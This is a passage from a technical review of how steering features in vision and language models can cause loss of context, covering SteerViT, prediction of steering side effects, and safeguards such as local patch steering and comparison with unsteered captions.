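In all of these experiments, an instruction caused the omission, not a changed feature. The difference is clearest in LLaVA, where the picture comes before the question and each position in the language model can draw only on earlier ones, so the question can't affect the vectors at the picture's positions in any layer. An instruction can change what the model takes from the cyclist's patches, but it can't remove the cyclist from them, as steering the image encoder can. The models that Shin tested are closed, so we can't check whether the same is true of them.

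Instructions can also change which places a model treats as important. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, prompted two VLMs to point to the places they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find a named object or to remember the scene for a memory test. When the object was present, Qwen3-VL's search points correlated at 0.73 with where people looked during the same search, but only at 0.15 with where people looked when memorising the scene. Its memory-test points correlated more strongly with where people looked when memorising (0.48) than when searching (0.35).

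The search result is partly trivial, because the prompt told the model to point at the object if it was visible. But even in scenes without the object, the search points matched people's searches better (0.45 against 0.19), which suggests that the model used information about where such objects usually appear. The second model, Gemma 4, gave similar results. Attention weights in both models showed a weaker version of this pattern, in layers that Zhang chose because they matched human gaze on a separate set of images. These results don't measure omissions, since a model can point at a keyboard and still represent the lamp in the corner. They do mean that a steering study has to use the same prompt in both conditions.

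Like people, models can leave something visible out of a report because of the task they were given, even though they could report it under a different task. The analogy fails in other respects. Human attention has limited capacity, and Shin argues that transformers don't have the same bottleneck. Zhang also cautions that similar behaviour needn't come from similar mechanisms, and found almost no match between the order of the models' search points and the order in which people looked.

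In the gorilla experiment, Simons and Chabris asked observers after the video whether they had seen anything unusual, and those who had missed the gorilla said no. The rib-counting models were not asked a similar question and gave only their count. A person who had noticed the star might also have left it out of a rib count, because nobody had asked about it. Even with a follow-up question, the models could have looked at the picture again, whereas the observers had only their memory of the video.

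### Steering compared with an instruction

The instruction "Describe the dog in detail" will make a caption leave out more of the street, even with the model's features unchanged. To show that raising the dog feature has a further effect, a study has to find that it causes more omission than an equally focused instruction. One way to match the two is to adjust the steering strength until the dog takes up the same share of words in both sets of captions.

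Suppose we have 100 street scenes in which the unsteered model reports the cyclist when asked openly. The invented results for two steering methods, both matched to the instruction in this way, might be:

| Condition | Cyclist missing from caption | Cyclist confirmed when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, "Describe the picture" | 10 | 96 |
| No steering, "Describe the dog in detail" | 60 | 95 |
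| Method A, "Describe the picture" | 60 | 94 |
| Method B, "Describe the picture" | 85 | 50 |

With Method A, captions leave out a lot of context, but no more than they do with the instruction, and the model can still confirm the cyclist almost every time when asked directly. Method B causes 25 more omissions than the instruction, and in about half of the scenes the model no longer confirms the cyclist. The direct question has to be asked while the steering is still on.

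The two columns can also lead to different conclusions. With a given method, the model might omit the cyclist from 60 captions, as many as with the instruction, but be unable to confirm the cyclist in half of the scenes. Someone who compared only the captions would wrongly conclude that the method had merely shifted the emphasis.

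## Can the loss of context be predicted or prevented?

The side effects of strengthening a feature are partly predictable in language models, but the published tests don't cover objects in cluttered pictures. Several safeguards could limit context loss, though few studies have checked whether they stop a vision model from missing other objects. Steering can also reduce context loss, because an unsteered encoder already misses much of a scene.

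### Steering as a cure for neglect

DINOv2 and similar encoders mostly represent whatever dominates a picture. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an indoor scene in which DINOv2 represents a cat and neglects a bookshelf and a remote control. With the paper's system, SteerViT, a user can type "bookshelf" and get a summary vector that represents the bookshelf instead.

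CLIP compares text with a finished image vector. SteerViT brings the text in while the encoder is still processing the picture:

1. A frozen text encoder, RoBERTa-Large, turns the prompt into one vector per token.
2. A small trained network maps those vectors into the image encoder's space.
3. In every other layer, each patch uses attention to take in a weighted sum of the prompt's vectors, $\hat Z$.
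4. A gate sets how much of that sum the layer adds to the patch's own vector $Z$.

$$Z' = Z + \tanh(\omega\,\alpha)\,\hat Z$$

Each layer learns its own $\alpha$, which starts at zero, so SteerViT's output is identical to DINOv2's when training begins. The factor $\omega$ is 1 during training. A user can lower it afterwards to weaken the prompt's influence, and setting it to 0 restores the original encoder.

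Ruthardt and colleagues trained only the added parts, about 21 million parameters, on 162,000 images with 2.28 million descriptions of things in them. For each description, SteerViT had to mark the patches that showed the object. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

where $y_i$ is the share of patch $i$ that the object covers and $p_i$ is the predicted probability for that patch. Each image had about 14 descriptions on average, so the encoder had to be able to find many different objects, but only one at a time. Nothing in the loss rewards it for still representing the cat when the prompt is "bookshelf".

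SteerViT is therefore trained conditioning rather than an edit to one feature. Its new layers learn what to add for each prompt, so nobody chooses a direction or sets its strength. We can't infer from its results what raising a "bookshelf" feature in an SAE would do.

To test SteerViT on secondary objects, the researchers took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of place, including kitchens and streets. They used an image editor to make five versions of each photograph, each with a different added object, such as a fruit bowl or a bottle of olive oil. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, the encoder had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among 495 pictures made from other photographs. The researchers used the same prompt for every picture. DINOv2 was correct 43.7% of the time and SteerViT 96.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

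A variant that added the text only after DINOv2's last layer still scored 93.3%. The frozen encoder's patch vectors must therefore contain most of the information needed to detect these objects, even though its summary vector represents them poorly. At least in this test, the information is missing mainly from the summary vector, and steering can correct that.

General quality fell slightly on average, from 75.5 to 74.5 over seven standard tests, but individual results varied. With the prompt "the dog", accuracy at telling dog breeds apart rose from 89.1% to 94.3%. With "the car", accuracy at telling car models apart fell from 83.8% to 77.7%. Lowering $\omega$ to 0.6 gave the best compromise, with quality slightly above DINOv2's and steerability still high. All of these tests score the thing named in the prompt, so they don't measure what happens to the rest of the picture.

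### Is the cat still there?

Ruthardt and colleagues don't test whether the cat is recoverable from a vector steered towards the bookshelf. The closest evidence comes from a control in which they gave SteerViT a wrong prompt, naming an object other than the one it had to match:

| Place | DINOv2 | SteerViT, right prompt | SteerViT, wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 54.8% | 99.2% | 44.4% |
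| Kitchen | 38.0% | 98.6% | 43.6% |
| Living room | 30.8% | 96.6% | 49.4% |
| Park | 56.7% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| Suburb | 34.3% | 97.7% | 56.0% |
| Street | 47.6% | 90.8% | 34.4% |
| Mean | 43.7% | 96.0% | 47.7% |

Ruthardt and colleagues use the large drop in accuracy from the right prompt to the wrong one as proof that the text controls the result. A comparison with unsteered DINOv2 is a better test of context loss. On average, steering towards something else left the unnamed object about as easy to match as it was without steering. But accuracy fell in two of the six places, by 10 points in bathrooms and 13 in streets.

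The average may also be too favourable. If every picture in a comparison had the same wrong prompt, such as "blender", the pictures that contained a blender would separate from the rest, leaving fewer wrong pictures to confuse with the right one. If DINOv2's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong objects, removing one of them would by itself raise its accuracy from 43.7% to about 51%. SteerViT's 47.7% could then hide a small loss.

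This control also differs from the cat example because the unnamed objects were secondary ones that DINOv2 already represented poorly, whereas the cat dominates its picture. And the wrong prompt will usually have named something that wasn't in the image, so the control doesn't show what happens when a visible target competes with the rest of the scene.

Another test used unedited photographs and required matching both an object and its setting. The right answer showed the named object in a scene similar to the one in the reference picture. The wrong answers showed either a similar scene without the object or the object in a different scene. SteerViT chose correctly 25.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2. This suggests that steering doesn't make the encoder worse at everything except the object. But the score doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so SteerViT could have improved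 by finding the object more often while becoming worse at matching the scene.

Steering can reduce detail within the target itself. Ruthardt and colleagues tested whether SteerViT could recognise a particular object, such as one person's mug among other mugs. With only the category ("mug") as a prompt, it scored 59.3 for ranking pictures of the right object, compared with 67.0 for DINOv2. A full description of the mug raised SteerViT's score to 77.3. Naming only the category evidently made the vector less useful for distinguishing members of that category, so a prompt can weaken visible details that it doesn't mention.

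The encoder may still represent the cat in earlier layers even if the steered summary has lost it. The DINOv2 version of SteerViT stays close to the original encoder until the last few layers. Setting $\omega$ to 0 restores the original vector, but that requires another run and doesn't show that the steered vector kept the cat. Researchers could directly test whether steered vectors keep objects the prompt doesn't name by editing a fruit bowl and a blender into the same kitchen, using the prompt "fruit bowl", and measuring how well the steered vectors match pictures by their blenders.

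### Predicting side effects before steering

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether a feature's side effects can be predicted from measurements taken before steering. The experiments used only language models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B). In each model, Duan steered 300 SAE features by adding the feature's direction at the last word of many short texts, then measured two kinds of side effect.

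Stability is how consistently a feature changes the model's output scores from one text to another. Collateral spread is how many other features change. To measure it, Duan counted the features in a later layer whose strength changed by more than 0.05, and divided by the size of the change in the model's output:

$$\tilde C = \frac{C}{E+\varepsilon}$$

Here $C$ is the average count, $E$ is the average size of the change in the output scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The division matters because a feature with a large effect on the output tends to move more features anyway.

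The predictors included how closely a feature's direction overlaps with others in the dictionary, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction affects the output scores. Duan fitted a linear model to these measurements and tested it on features left out of the fitting. In a separate trial, the researcher used the predictions to pick "clean" and "messy" features, then steered both groups on new texts:

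| Language model | Correlation of predicted and measured count | $\tilde C$, predicted clean | $\tilde C$, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.56 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

These are rank correlations, so a value of 1 would mean that the predictions ranked the features perfectly. The correlations are far below 1, but the predictions are still useful. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about 26% less collateral spread for the same effect. The difference was 13% in GPT-2, 4% in Gemma, and too small in Pythia to distinguish from chance.

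The best predictor of collateral count was overlap between directions in GPT-2, but a direction's total effect on the output scores in Pythia and Llama. A rule learned from one dictionary may therefore fail on another. The linear model also has to be trained on a sample of features that someone has already steered and measured for side effects before it can predict the rest.

A researcher could make the same measurements in a vision model such as CLIP, computing how much the dog direction overlaps with every other feature, which features are active with it in ordinary photographs, and how it shifts the similarity to each label. Whether these measurements would predict context loss is unknown. Duan steered one word position with a small push, whereas the CLIP experiments often set a feature to a high strength on every patch.

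Collateral spread also counts every changed feature equally. If raising "dog" also raises "fur", the count goes up harmlessly, while a change in a single feature could remove the cyclist from the answer. A vision version should predict how many visible objects the model stops reporting, and which ones. The prediction would have to depend on the scene as well as the feature, because a dog direction that overlaps with "bicycle" is harmless in a picture without a bicycle.

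### Changing the target and sparing the rest

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), another study of language models, names two things a steering test should measure: efficacy, which is success at changing the target, and specificity, which is success at changing only the target. A method can do well on one and badly on the other.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured both for Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses SAE features from a plain-language request. They requested 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, while two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Another language model rated the behaviour and coherence of each answer out of 5:

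| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer was better than the prompt at producing the requested behaviour, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the larger model's by 13.5. The size of the drop also depended on the target behaviour. The smaller model's accuracy was 60.8% when it was steered to be concise, but 24.7%, about chance level, when it was steered to be educational. Sprejer and colleagues also counted responses without an answer in the required format as wrong, which probably accounts for some of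 these errors.

The tests used only the default steering strength, so a weaker setting might have done less harm. Much of the damage also looks general, since many steered answers were incoherent. The context loss that is hardest to notice occurs in a fluent caption that leaves out the cyclist, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about images. Even so, someone who measured only behaviour would have ranked the most damaging method first.

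In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (ICML workshop poster, 2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered language models away from stereotypes. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The overall scores did not show this. They hypothesise that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviours. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) offers a related explanation for spillover in language models, which is that different behaviours share some internal directions, much as overlapping features do.

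*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) provides some direct evidence from a model that reads medical images. The researchers steered SAE features and used a language model to score on-target and off-target changes in the reports. Steering produced more off-target changes than on-target ones. Both kinds appeared in 27.4% of cases, and about 35% showed no change. These results show that feature steering can disturb the rest of an image report, but they don't measure how often context is lost, because an off-target change can be an added or altered statement as well as a missing one.

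How often a feature was active didn't predict its off-target score, and Duan also found frequency to be a weak predictor. A trial run in one direction was more informative. Across 67 features, the off-target effects of pushing a feature up and down had a rank correlation of 0.71, so a feature that disturbs other content when suppressed will probably also do so when strengthened.

*Dr. No* (2026) makes specificity part of the goal of steering. It uses SAE features to make VLMs decline questions that a picture can't answer, and judges the result partly by how many answerable questions they still answer correctly. A similar test for context loss would measure how many questions about the rest of the picture they still answer correctly.

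### What each safeguard needs to know

Lowering the strength is the simplest safeguard, but finding a safe setting requires measuring both the target and the context at several strengths. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested a range of steering strengths in a small language model. At strength 20, accuracy on MMLU was 40.0%, compared with 42.3% without steering, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on questions answered from memory was 31.6% without steering, 29.8% at strength 30 and 28.2% at strength 40. A push of the same size in a random direction changed the model's word probabilities more than half as much as steering did, so much of the disturbance wasn't specific to the chosen direction.

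*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) ran a similar sweep in a vision transformer while suppressing the effect of written words on the model's answers, and tracked accuracy on clean images with one label each. As a further precaution, its method changed only patches where the chosen direction was already present. A method that strengthens the dog feature could likewise leave patches with no dog signal unchanged, but it would still change any cyclist patch that weakly activated the feature.

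Acting on selected patches requires knowing where the target is. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on 100 COCO images by removing an object from a VLM's description or replacing it with another. They trained the link between the image encoder and the language model so that existing SAE features for text could describe image patches. Their method, VISTA, then steers only the patches inside a hand-labelled box. They compared it with an earlier SAE method for CLIP, which they ran on the whole image and on the box alone. These are the replacement results:

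| Method | Replaced, no inventions | Replaced, with inventions | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier CLIP method, whole image | 8 | 49 | 43 |
| Earlier CLIP method, object's patches | 23 | 14 | 63 |
| VISTA with DINOv2, object's patches | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| VISTA with CLIP, object's patches | 7 | 4 | 89 |

Restricting the earlier method to the object's patches cut the number of descriptions with invented content from 49 to 14, although steering also failed more often. Among successful replacements, the share without invented content rose from 14% to 62%. These results support local steering, but the scoring doesn't count omissions, so a description that replaced a cat with a dog and left out everything else could still get full marks. In one printed example, after a cat was removed from a couch, the description included a person who wasn't in the image and no longer mentioned the pillow.

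Which patches to steer also depends on the encoder. With one language model, the patch where an object's feature was most active lay inside the object's bounding box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, but only 20.1% for CLIP. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA needs the object's own CLIP patches. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the CLIP result, because Han and colleagues showed that a feature's most active patch need not be the one that matters. In one of their examples, a "roaring face" feature in CLIP needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Steering only the most active patch may therefore miss part of what the feature represents.

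A method that intervenes only when context is at risk needs a warning signal. Context-aware Attention Intervention uses uncertainty about the next word, and SPARC uses a sudden rise in attention to an image patch. Neither signal catches every omission. VS2's gate prevents steering when the SAE reconstructs the image poorly, and setting its threshold requires only unlabelled images. But a reconstruction that is good overall can still lack a small object.

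A user can detect lost context by comparing the steered caption with an unsteered one, without knowing in advance which object is at risk. If only the unsteered caption mentions a cyclist, the user can ask about the cyclist or look at the image again. This check requires an extra run and misses anything that both captions leave out. Automatically adding back every missing object would also restore any hallucinated objects that steering had correctly removed.

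Captions can also differ by chance. Suppose two unsteered captions of the same street disagree about the cyclist in 15 of 100 scenes. If steering removes the cyclist from 18 of the 100 captions, that is weak evidence of harm. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing outputs from matched prompts and limiting the expected share of false discoveries. The same precaution would matter with COCO's 80 kinds of object, because testing each kind separately at the usual 5% level would flag about four even if steering had no effect.

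For a particular picture, the user only needs to know what the unsteered model found. To judge a steering method in general, someone needs many pictures with reliable labels. The existing tests come close to context loss in different ways:

| Safeguard | What it needs | Closest test of context loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower strength | Target and context scores at several strengths | Recall of all labelled objects at two SPARC strengths |
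| Selected patches | The target's location and an encoder with local features | Kravets and colleagues counted inventions, but not omissions |
| Risky moments | A reliable warning signal | SPARC kept recall about level; Context-aware Attention Intervention has no recall figures |
| Refusal after poor reconstruction | Typical errors on unlabelled images | VS2's gate, with one correct label per picture |
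| Comparison with an unsteered run | A second run and an estimate of chance variation | Shin's cross-check of text reports, without feature steering |

SPARC has the best evidence because Jung and colleagues measured recall, though not separately for the objects around a chosen target. Kravets and colleagues' images would allow a stricter test with little extra work. A researcher could steer either the whole image or only the target's patches, and count how many of the other labelled objects disappear in each case.
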